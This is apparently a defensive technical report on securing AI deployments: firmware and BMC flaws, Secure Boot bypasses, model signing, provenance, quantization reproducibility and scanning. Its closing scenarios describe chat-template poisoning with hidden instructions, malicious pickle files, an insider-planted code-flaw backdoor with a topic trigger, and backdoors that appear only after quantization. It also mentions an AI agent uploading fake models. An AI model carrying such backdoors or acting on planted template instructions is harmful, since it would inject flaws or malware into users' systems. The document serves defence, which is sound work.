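HPE released its builds about three weeks after the advisory, which is quick for firmware. Installing them is harder, since a firmware update normally means restarting the server. Anthropic warns in *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) that the fix could take months to reach deployed machines, and estimates that critical UEFI fixes in general take six to 12 months or more. Moore expects this flaw to survive indefinitely in servers that no longer receive updates.

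The Linux entries in the table could easily mislead someone reading a scan report. Debian, Ubuntu and Amazon package EDK II as firmware for virtual machines. If a team updates that package, an ordinary scanner will stop reporting CVE-2026-97631 on the host, but the physical server's boot firmware will be unchanged. The scanner could also keep flagging the package on a server whose manufacturer has already supplied a fix for the boot firmware. In both cases the scanner correctly matches the package to the CVE, but its result applies only to the packaged copy of the code and not to the copy in the server's boot firmware.

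### Gaps in Secure Boot

Secure Boot relies on a chain of keys stored in the firmware. An attacker who has one of those keys, or can find a signed program with a flaw, can pass the signature check.

The PKfail flaw arose because some manufacturers shipped products with a test key from AMI that was never meant for customers. The private half of the key had leaked, and anyone who had it could approve their own boot software. Binarly, a company that scans firmware, searched tens of thousands of UEFI images and found the problem in hundreds of device models from Dell, HP, Lenovo, Fujitsu, Supermicro and others. The affected firmware dated from May 2012 to June 2024, according to SecurityWeek.

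Firmware scanners do this kind of search well because the leaked key is a fixed piece of data, which a scanner can find without any version information. Binarly (2026) has since expanded its collection to 80,000 images spanning more than ten years. Such a collection can show how widely manufacturers repeated a mistake, but not how many servers still run the affected releases or whether an attacker has altered the firmware on any of them.

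CERT/CC, a vulnerability coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, reported in June 2026 that attackers could bypass Secure Boot with old versions of shim, a small program that starts Linux when Secure Boot is on. Microsoft had signed these versions, most of them 0.9 or earlier, according to *Microsoft-signed UEFI shim bootloaders vulnerable to Secure Boot bypass* (2026). The remedy is to add them to a list of forbidden software that the firmware checks at start-up.

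An attacker can bring an old shim to a server that never contained one, so searching the disk for shim doesn't show whether the server is vulnerable. The team needs to check whether the server's forbidden list is current, but an SBOM has no obvious place to record that an entry is missing from that list.

In a third case from 2026, nearly identical flaws received different CVE numbers. GIGABYTE confirmed that a logic error in AMI's firmware, listed under one CVE number, affected its products. Cisco told CERT/CC that two of the CVEs did not affect it, but that its UCS servers had a variation of the problem, to which it gave a third number. A search of Cisco's products for the first two would have found nothing. Cisco released updates and said there was no workaround, so servers without the update remained exposed.

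### Demonstrations on real servers

Supermicro's BMCs check a signature before accepting new firmware. NVIDIA's security researchers found a flaw that bypassed the check, and Supermicro patched it in January 2025. In September 2025, Binarly published a way to bypass the patch and a second flaw of the same kind.

The BMC relied on a table inside the image to decide which parts of the image to check. An attacker could alter that table so that the check covered an untouched copy of the original code, and passed with the genuine signature, while the BMC ran different code. The attacker first needed administrator access to the BMC, but a successful attack could let temporary access outlast a new operating system and a changed password.

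Firmware changes made by one customer of a rented server can remain when the next customer takes it over. In 2019, the firmware security company Eclypsium rented a physical server from IBM's cloud service, made a harmless change to its BMC firmware and added a BMC user account. The researchers returned the server and later rented the same machine again. IBM's cleaning process had removed the account but left the altered firmware in place. IBM responded by reinstalling BMC firmware between customers.

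That experiment covered one provider seven years ago, so it is poor evidence about GPU clouds today. The question it raised is still useful to ask a provider.

### Confirmed attacks

The best-known BMC case is CVE-2024-54085, a flaw in AMI's MegaRAC firmware, which many server makers use. It let anyone who could reach the BMC's management interface get in without a password. Eclypsium disclosed it in March 2025 with the maximum severity score of 10. The servers it confirmed as vulnerable included HPE's Cray XD670, which holds eight NVIDIA GPUs and which HPE sells for AI work.

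CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities in June 2025, the first BMC flaw listed there. The listing is stronger evidence than a laboratory demonstration, but CISA counts attempted attacks as well as successful ones, and it identified neither attackers nor victims. It is therefore unclear whether anyone used the flaw against a GPU server or changed any firmware after getting in, though an attacker who controls a BMC can do a lot of damage without changing its firmware.

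iLOBleed is clearer evidence of altered BMC firmware. Amnpardaz found it on real servers, where attackers had used it to wipe the disks repeatedly. Wiping a disk is a noisy thing to do with malware this well hidden, which suggests that quieter uses would be harder to discover.

Attackers have also altered UEFI firmware in the flash chip. In 2018, the security company ESET reported LoJax, which a Russian-linked group had used against government organisations in Europe. LoJax restored its Windows malware after the owner reinstalled the operating system or replaced the disk. BlackLotus, which ESET analysed in 2023, bypassed Secure Boot but kept its files on the disk, so erasing the whole disk could remove it.

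LoJax and BlackLotus targeted Windows, whereas most AI servers run Linux. They prove that criminals and spies can use boot malware in real attacks, but not how often anyone uses it against servers. Firmware malware is also unusually likely to go uncounted, because few organisations read the contents of their flash chips.

### GPUs and network cards

A large GPU server has far more firmware than the four pieces described earlier. NVIDIA's updates for its DGX H100 server cover parts including the GPUs, the switches that connect them, network cards and power supplies. Several of these have their own version numbers and can need updates at different times.

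NVIDIA's tools can list each GPU's firmware version, so an inventory is fairly easy to make. But the device itself reports the version, as it did with iLOBleed, so compromised firmware could report a false one. NVIDIA's recent data-centre GPUs check a signature before running their firmware, which makes tampering harder if the check works. Supermicro's experience is a reason to test that check.

The danger from network cards has been public since at least 2010, when Loïc Duflot and Yves-Alexis Perez of the French cybersecurity agency exploited a flaw in a Broadcom card's remote-management code. They took control of the card over the network and showed how an attacker could then use the card's access to the computer's memory to take over the computer.

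Modern servers can restrict that access with an input-output memory management unit (IOMMU), which limits each device to the memory it needs. Network cards in AI clusters often transfer data directly to and from GPU memory, and NVIDIA warns in the documentation for NCCL, its library for communication between GPUs, that the IOMMU can slow these transfers or make them hang. An operator who turns off the IOMMU to avoid these problems gives the network card's firmware access to more memory, possibly including the memory that holds the weights.

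### Changing a model while it runs

None of the confirmed firmware attacks described here altered an AI model. The closest demonstration is GPUHammer, which University of Toronto researchers published in 2025. In this attack, which does not use firmware, a program repeatedly accesses parts of a GPU's memory until a nearby bit changes. Changing one well-chosen bit in an image classifier's weights cut its accuracy from 80% to 0.1%.

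The weight file on disk was intact, so its hash would still have matched. NVIDIA advised customers to switch on error correction, which can repair single-bit changes. It would not stop malicious firmware from changing values through normal memory writes, because the memory would store them as ordinary data.

Ruining a model is much easier than planting a backdoor in it, because a backdoor normally requires coordinated changes to many weights. An attacker with enough control of a server to make those changes also has simpler options, such as editing the chat template or stealing the weights. For most organisations, a compromised BMC is therefore a more realistic threat to a model than tampered GPU firmware. Keeping BMCs on an isolated network is a cheap first defence that requires no scanner.

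## What a scanner would have to cover

Anyone checking the example chat assistant has to ask the same five questions about its container image, its firmware and its weights, which makes 15 questions in all. The table gives the best available check for each, though some are weak.

| | What is present? | Does it have known flaws? | Does it contain malicious code? | Is it the producer's file? | Does it behave as promised? |
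|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Container image | SBOM recorded during the build, plus a list of files that belong to no package | CVE matching for packages; none for unrecognised files | Malware scan of every file, then a monitored test run | Digest, signature and build provenance | Functional tests in isolation |
| Firmware | Manufacturer's SBOM and a list of every device that holds firmware | Manufacturer's advisory for the exact release | Search of a copy read from the chip; none if it is encrypted | Device attestation; none for devices that don't support it | None |
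| Weights, template and companion code | Inventory with a hash of every file | None for the weights; CVE matching for the program that loads them | Inspection of the whole file, template allowlist and restricted loader | Signature over the complete set of files; none for most quantized copies | Ordinary tests; none that reliably finds a hidden trigger |

The lack of a check for known flaws in weights would matter most if researchers found a backdoor in a popular model, because scanners would have no standard place to look it up. A public list of the hashes of known malicious models would partly solve this problem. KIberblick used this kind of hash comparison to find one of the timdedid models in Ollama's library.

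Even an inventory can be hard to fill in. Ngo, of Microsoft, considers the tools for generating AI SBOMs underdeveloped. A team that downloads a finished model can build its inventory only from the files and the published description. For a closed model, the team may have little more than the vendor's name, a version and a hash.

### When each check runs

| Moment | Image | Weights | Firmware |
|---|---|---|---|
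| On download | Compare the digest and verify the signature | Hash the files, verify the signature and inspect every byte | Verify the manufacturer's signature on the update |
| At build | Record the SBOM and provenance | Record the source, tool and settings of any quantization or fine-tuning | Nothing to do |
| Before deployment | Match CVEs and refuse unsigned images | Hash the files again and test the model's behaviour | Compare the device's measurements with the manufacturer's |
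| While running | Match the stored SBOM against new CVEs | Monitor replies and network connections | Repeat the attestation after each restart |

A check on weights can run too early to be useful. Kubernetes can verify an image's signature before it starts a container, but many model servers download their weights after that point. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) examined this problem in KServe, an open-source platform for serving models. If KServe fetches a model from cloud storage or Hugging Face, its downloader is the only part of the platform that handles every byte, so the check has to run there.

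Packaging the model as a container image avoids the problem, because Kubernetes can then verify the model's digest before anything starts. It also speeds up repeat starts considerably. When the image was already on the machine, a 140-gigabyte model was ready in 11.7 seconds, compared with 40.7 minutes when KServe downloaded it again from storage. The first start, however, took about twice as long as an ordinary download. Kliukovkin wrote KServe's code for this method, but has published the test scripts and raw data.

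A file can also change between the check and its use. KServe's downloader runs once, so a model server that crashes and restarts reads the same files again without a new check. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends verifying a model straight after download and again just before loading it. Mounting the files read-only would also stop the model server from changing them.

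### Pinning files by hash

To pin a model, the team records the hash of every file in the approved version and stores the hashes somewhere other than the model's download page. Before each use, the team recomputes the hashes and refuses to load the model if any differ. For a container image, it uses the digest in the same way.

A matching hash proves only that the files are the ones the team approved, and a hash copied from the download page offers little protection if an attacker controls that page. Pinning also preserves old flaws, so a team that pins its vLLM image has to schedule updates and approve each new digest.

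### Signing models and images

A signature lets the team accept a file it has never seen before, provided it trusts the signer. The main standard for models is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), which Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, present as a format for models of any type and size. OpenSSF is the Open Source Security Foundation. Signing and verification work as follows:

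1. The producer computes a hash of each file, including the weights, configuration and tokenizer.
2. It lists the files and their hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest.
3. It publishes the signature as a separate file, which leaves the model itself unchanged.
4. The user checks that the signer is someone they trust to publish this model, then checks the signature.
5. The user computes the hashes again and compares them with the manifest.

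The producer can sign with a long-lived key, but anyone who steals that key can sign malicious files. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes an alternative in which the training system proves its identity to a certificate authority, which issues a certificate valid only long enough to sign one model. Sigstore records the signature and certificate in a transparency log. If a rogue employee signs a model in the company's name, the company can detect it from the log entry, but only if someone is monitoring the log.

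Container images can be signed with Sigstore too, and tools such as Kyverno can make Kubernetes refuse an image that lacks an approved signature.

A valid signature shows who signed the files and that nobody has changed them since, but Mir2k could have signed the trojan models too. An attacker who controls the storage could also supply an older model with known problems, or a different model from the same producer. Kliukovkin therefore proposes checking the signer, the signed model name and, where available, the version.

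CoSAI recommends signing a model as early as possible, because an insider could alter it between training and publication. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* explains that the company signs models in its NGC catalogue just before publishing them. One of its examples is Meta's Llama 3.1. NVIDIA's signature on that model shows that the user has the copy NVIDIA published, but not that NVIDIA's copy matches Meta's.

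Some organisations sign only the weights or the image. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) found that this leaves templates and wrapper code open to change, and that signing and verifying the whole release prevents the attack it studied. A safetensors model's template is usually a separate file, so a signature on the weights alone does not cover it.

### Build provenance

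Build provenance is a signed record of how a file was made, which a signature on the file alone doesn't show. The record might state that a particular build service produced an image from a particular version of vLLM's source code. *Kettle* (2026) describes the common format, in which a statement identifies the finished file by its hash, names the type of claim and gives the claim itself.

SLSA's *Build* sets levels for such records. SLSA stands for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts.

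- **Level 1:** The producer records how it built the package, which mainly helps to find mistakes.
- **Level 2:** A hosted build service generates and signs the record, which protects against tampering after the build.
- **Level 3:** The build service is also hardened against tampering during the build.

The user needs expected values to compare the record with, and *A Difference Without a Distinction* (2026) lists three SLSA methods for setting them. The user can accept the first release and look for changes in later ones, the producer can state what to expect, or the source repository can contain the expected values. None of these would necessarily have stopped the malicious Trivy 0.69.4, because it came from Trivy's real release system.

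#### Quantized copies

For model weights, the chain of signatures often breaks at quantization. Whoever makes the quantized copy can sign it, but the signature doesn't prove that they made it faithfully from the original. To prove that, someone has to repeat the quantization and get exactly the same file.

In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) checked 198 of the most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face. None recorded everything needed to repeat the quantization, partly because GGUF has no field for the compiler or its settings. Some of the files may still be reproducible, because a determined user could guess the missing settings.

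Liu and Tsai tried to reproduce eight files from four Qwen repositories whose publisher had disclosed unusually good information. Using only that information, they reproduced one file exactly. They reproduced seven after copying the precision of each block of weights from the published file and working out a compiler setting that affects rounding. They also tried to recreate a calibration file, which tells the quantizer which weights matter most. Even with the same text and software release, none of its 186 entries matched exactly, and using the recreated file changed 141 of the model's 335 blocks of weights. Publishers therefore need to supply the calibration file itself.

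An approximate match is much weaker evidence. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, up to about two million small random edits could pass as normal variation between computers. Editing only the values for a single word made the model complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot", and the statistical tests did not detect the changes.

Making new files exactly reproducible would take little effort. A single compiler setting made the results agree on the two types of computer that Liu and Tsai compared, with no measurable loss of quality. In September 2026, llama.cpp did not yet use this setting by default.

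### Measured boot and device attestation

Hashes and signatures on disk are only useful if the server reports them honestly. Measured boot keeps a record of what the server ran when it started:

1. A trusted piece of code computes a hash, m, of the next piece of firmware before running it.
2. It sends m to a security chip, which updates a stored value r to hash(r, m). Software can't set r directly, so later code can't erase an earlier entry.
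3. Each stage does the same for the next, up to the operating system.
4. Another computer sends a random number, and the chip signs that number together with r. The random number prevents an attacker from replaying an old answer.
5. The other computer checks the signature and compares r with the value it expects.

Secure Boot blocks unsigned code. Measured boot only records what ran, so another system has to act on that record to provide protection, for example by withholding the key to the encrypted weights.

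According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), each NVIDIA GPU that supports attestation contains a secret fixed in the hardware. The GPU combines this secret with measurements of its firmware to create the key that signs its reports. *EnclaveX* (2026) describes how a verifier then identifies the driver and firmware versions, fetches NVIDIA's reference measurements for them and compares every value. A full match means that the GPU is genuine and runs firmware that NVIDIA released, though that firmware could still have an undiscovered flaw.

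Attestation is most useful with confidential computing, in which the processor encrypts a virtual machine's memory so the host can't read or alter it. *C8s* (2026) describes a signed report that covers the virtual machine's firmware, kernel, file system and workload. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that the protection extends to the GPU, including the weights in its memory and the data on its connections. If vLLM ran inside such a virtual machine and checked the weights there, an altered host kernel could no longer give the hashing program one file and vLLM another.

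The coverage is still incomplete. The virtual machine's report covers its own virtual boot firmware but not the UEFI firmware on the motherboard, and the GPU's report covers only the GPU. Checking the BMC's firmware requires a server with a separate security chip that measures it. A start-up measurement can also miss code that enters later through a flaw, as could happen in an attack on a network-booting server.

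### Reading every byte of a model

A thorough model scanner would work through the whole download:

1. Identify each file's format from its contents, since the extension may be wrong.
2. Read the header and check that every block of weights lies inside the file and doesn't overlap another.
3. Flag any data that belongs to no block, apart from the short padding that some formats use.
4. Open every archive, including archives inside other archives, and inspect any pickle data.
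5. Extract the chat template and compare its hash with a list of approved templates.
6. List all Python files, installation scripts and package requirements, and find any setting that makes the loader run them.
7. Hash every file while reading it.

These steps would have flagged the trojan in both Mir2k models. They would also have exposed the fake Llama and Mistral models that the ARTEX agent uploaded, because those uploads contained Python files but no weights.

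Passing all seven steps shows that the files have the correct structure and contain no unexplained data. Files with a backdoor, or with malware hidden in the least significant bits of the weights, would still pass.

### Failed and incomplete scans

Attackers have repeatedly got files past PickleScan by making it stop with an error, so a scanner should reject anything it can't finish reading. Signature checks need the same rule. In Kliukovkin's design, the model doesn't start if the signature is missing, or if the verifier crashes or can't reach the service it needs. Otherwise, an attacker who controls the storage could get past the check by deleting the signature.

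The drawback is that an attacker or an ordinary network fault can stop the service. Kliukovkin accepts this and offers a warning mode for organisations that are still adding signatures, but stresses that the mode gives no protection, so a team that never leaves it only gets a log of its problems.

A scanner should also report what it did not check. For the example deployment, it might report that it matched every Ubuntu package against CVEs, found 40 files that belong to no package, read all 140 gigabytes of weights, and had no access to the firmware of the BMC or network card. The security team could then decide whether those gaps are acceptable. This needs no new research and would have prevented many of the misleading clean results in the controlled tests.

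### Scan more, verify more, allow less or isolate

Scanning works on existing files without anyone's cooperation, including files from publishers who will never sign them, and it has caught most of the malware that researchers have found on public hubs. More thorough scanning would also close gaps caused by carelessness, such as ignoring data after the last block of weights. But attackers can keep testing files against a public scanner until one passes, and an AI agent can now do this at low cost. Scanners are also attractive targets, and attacks on Trivy and KICS have affected their users.

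Checking provenance does not require recognising malware. Any change to a signed file causes a mismatch, however clever or new the attack, and false alarms, a problem when scanning whole registries, are rare. But a provenance check only moves trust to the signer, who may be an attacker or a publisher whose account an attacker has taken over.

A rule that permits only safetensors and restricted loaders removes a class of attack with few drawbacks, because the loader can't call dangerous functions, even those a blocklist has missed. Trail of Bits, which makes a pickle scanner, still advises people to avoid pickle if they can. But some models exist only as pickle files or need their own Python code, and teams under pressure make exceptions. The rule also doesn't address chat templates or backdoors.

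Isolation is the only one of these approaches that can limit an attack nobody has recognised. A model server that can't open outside connections can't send out stolen passwords, and an assistant without permission to run commands can't follow a template's instruction to download a script. But a useful assistant needs some access to data and tools, which an attacker can misuse. Isolation also can't stop a model from giving a wrong answer, because answers are supposed to leave the server. An ordinary container is a fairly weak barrier because it shares the host's kernel.

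These approaches fail for different reasons, so they work well together. A team with little time could start by restricting formats and outgoing connections, since neither requires investigating alarms.

### The March 2026 guidance

Official advice combines all of these approaches. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026) lists the changes the agency made to its supply-chain guidance with partners in Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. The new sections include advice to quarantine outside data on isolated systems and to test a model's performance before and during use. NCSC-NZ, the New Zealand partner, published the joint guidance on 6 March.

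For models, the full text from NCSC-NZ recommends using formats that hold only weights or can't execute code, and running loaders in safe mode. The agencies believe these measures "rarely have significant downsides", which is a little optimistic for teams that use libraries such as flair or NeMo, but fair for most people who download a popular language model. The agencies also recommend checking hashes and signatures and keeping a registry of model versions that the organisation has tested and approved.

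The agencies warn that verifying a file's integrity doesn't reveal changes made before publication. They suggest model scanners but tell organisations to assess each tool themselves, because its effectiveness can be hard to verify.

The agencies say much less about hardware. They advise organisations to require signed drivers and firmware, enable verified boot, keep logs and put management systems on a separate network with its own authentication. This is sound advice for a BMC, but they don't explain how to check the firmware already on a server. They also never mention chat templates, although researchers had already shown how to poison them. An organisation could follow the guidance closely and still miss the timdedid attack.

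### Adoption and cost

Williams and Migues (2025) provide the best figures on adoption in *Establishing a Baseline of Software Supply Chain Security Task Adoption*. They interviewed 61 people at nine companies with mature security teams and scored each practice from 0 (not started) to 1 (fully adopted).

| Practice | Average score |
|---|---|
| Using automated security scanners | 0.97 |
| Supplying SBOMs to customers | 0.19 |
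| Supplying provenance to customers | 0.08 |
| Using SBOMs received from suppliers | 0.03 |
| Making reproducible builds | 0.03 |

Companies saw the value of reproducible builds but did not want to spend time and resources building everything more than once. The interviews took place in 2022 and 2023, before OMS existed, so the scores may have risen since. But these companies had made a particular effort on supply-chain security, and the average company was probably further behind.

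More recent evidence suggests that provenance is still difficult. *S3C2 Summit 2025-09* (2026) describes an industry meeting where many participants were unsure how to interpret SLSA's levels, and companies struggled with the volume of records and with replacing keys.

Model producers have started to sign their models. NVIDIA has signed all of its own models in the NGC catalogue since March 2025. IBM signs its Granite models but calls the feature experimental. OpenSSF describes a prototype for Kaggle, Google's data-science site, that signs models automatically during upload. Kliukovkin says that checking the signature when a server loads a model is still mostly manual, so far fewer users seem to benefit.

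The extra computing time is not a good reason to skip these checks. Kliukovkin found that hashing a 140-gigabyte model during the download added less than 0.1% to the time. Hashing it afterwards added 53%, or about 20 minutes on a fairly slow cloud disk, because the computer had to read the whole file again. The work for staff is likely to be a larger burden. Someone has to choose which signers to trust, review new templates, replace keys and decide what to do when a valid model fails its check, even at night.

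### Five attacks on the example deployment

Suppose the team downloads its model to an isolated machine, inspects every byte there, and records the hashes. Suppose it also pins the vLLM image by digest, keeps the BMC on a separate network, and stops vLLM from downloading anything by itself.

**Malicious pickle.** The attacker uploads a copy of a popular model with malicious code in a `.bin` file. The format rule rejects the file on download, so the code never runs. If the team had exempted this model from the rule, PyTorch's weights-only mode would block most such code, and the isolated machine would limit the harm from anything that got through. A signature would not help, because the file is exactly what the attacker published.

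An attacker can poison a model's template by adding a hidden instruction that appears when a user types a common phrase. The scanner extracts the template on download, finds that its hash is not on the approved list, and holds the model until someone reads the template. If the attacker waits four days before changing the template, as Mir2k did, the team keeps using the version it approved and has to repeat the check before accepting an update. If someone edited the template on the server's disk, its hash would no longer match when the team checked the files before loading.

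**Altered image.** The attacker replaces the image behind vLLM's `latest` tag. The pinned digest stops this attack because the server still requests the old image. A malicious new release from the publisher's real account is harder to stop, because it could have a valid signature and accurate provenance. A malware scan might catch it, but waiting a week before adopting new releases would probably work better, since the malicious Trivy and KICS images were all removed within a day. The team would need to make exceptions for urgent security fixes.

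The separate network makes it hard for an attacker to reach the BMC and modify its firmware. If the attacker does reach it, the BMC should reject any update without the manufacturer's signature, although flaws in Supermicro's check let altered firmware through. On a server with a security chip that measures the BMC, attestation would reveal the change. On other servers, every scan of the image and weights would still come back clean, and the team would need a hardware reader to find the altered code. If the attacker used the BMC to edit the weights on disk, the hash check before loading would catch the edit unless the attacker had also changed the kernel.

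An employee of the company that makes a model could plant a backdoor by training the model to add a security flaw to its code whenever a request mentions a particular product. The company, unaware of this, would sign the finished model. The team's checks would find a complete inventory, no flaws listed in any database, no malicious code in the files and a valid signature. The model would also pass its behaviour tests, because nobody would think to mention the product. Microsoft's trigger scanner might find a fixed phrase, but a trigger based on a general topic would be much harder to detect.

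The employee could make the backdoor even harder to find by designing it to appear only after quantization. Liu and Tsai describe earlier attacks of this kind, in which the original weights behave normally. Someone who repeated the quantization would get exactly the same file and wrongly take the match as reassurance. Testing the original model would not reveal the backdoor either, so the team should at least test the quantized version it runs.

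The team's remaining protection is to review the assistant's code before using it, as it should with code from any source. If someone later discovers the backdoor, the signature shows which company released the model, and the hashes let other users check whether they have the same files.
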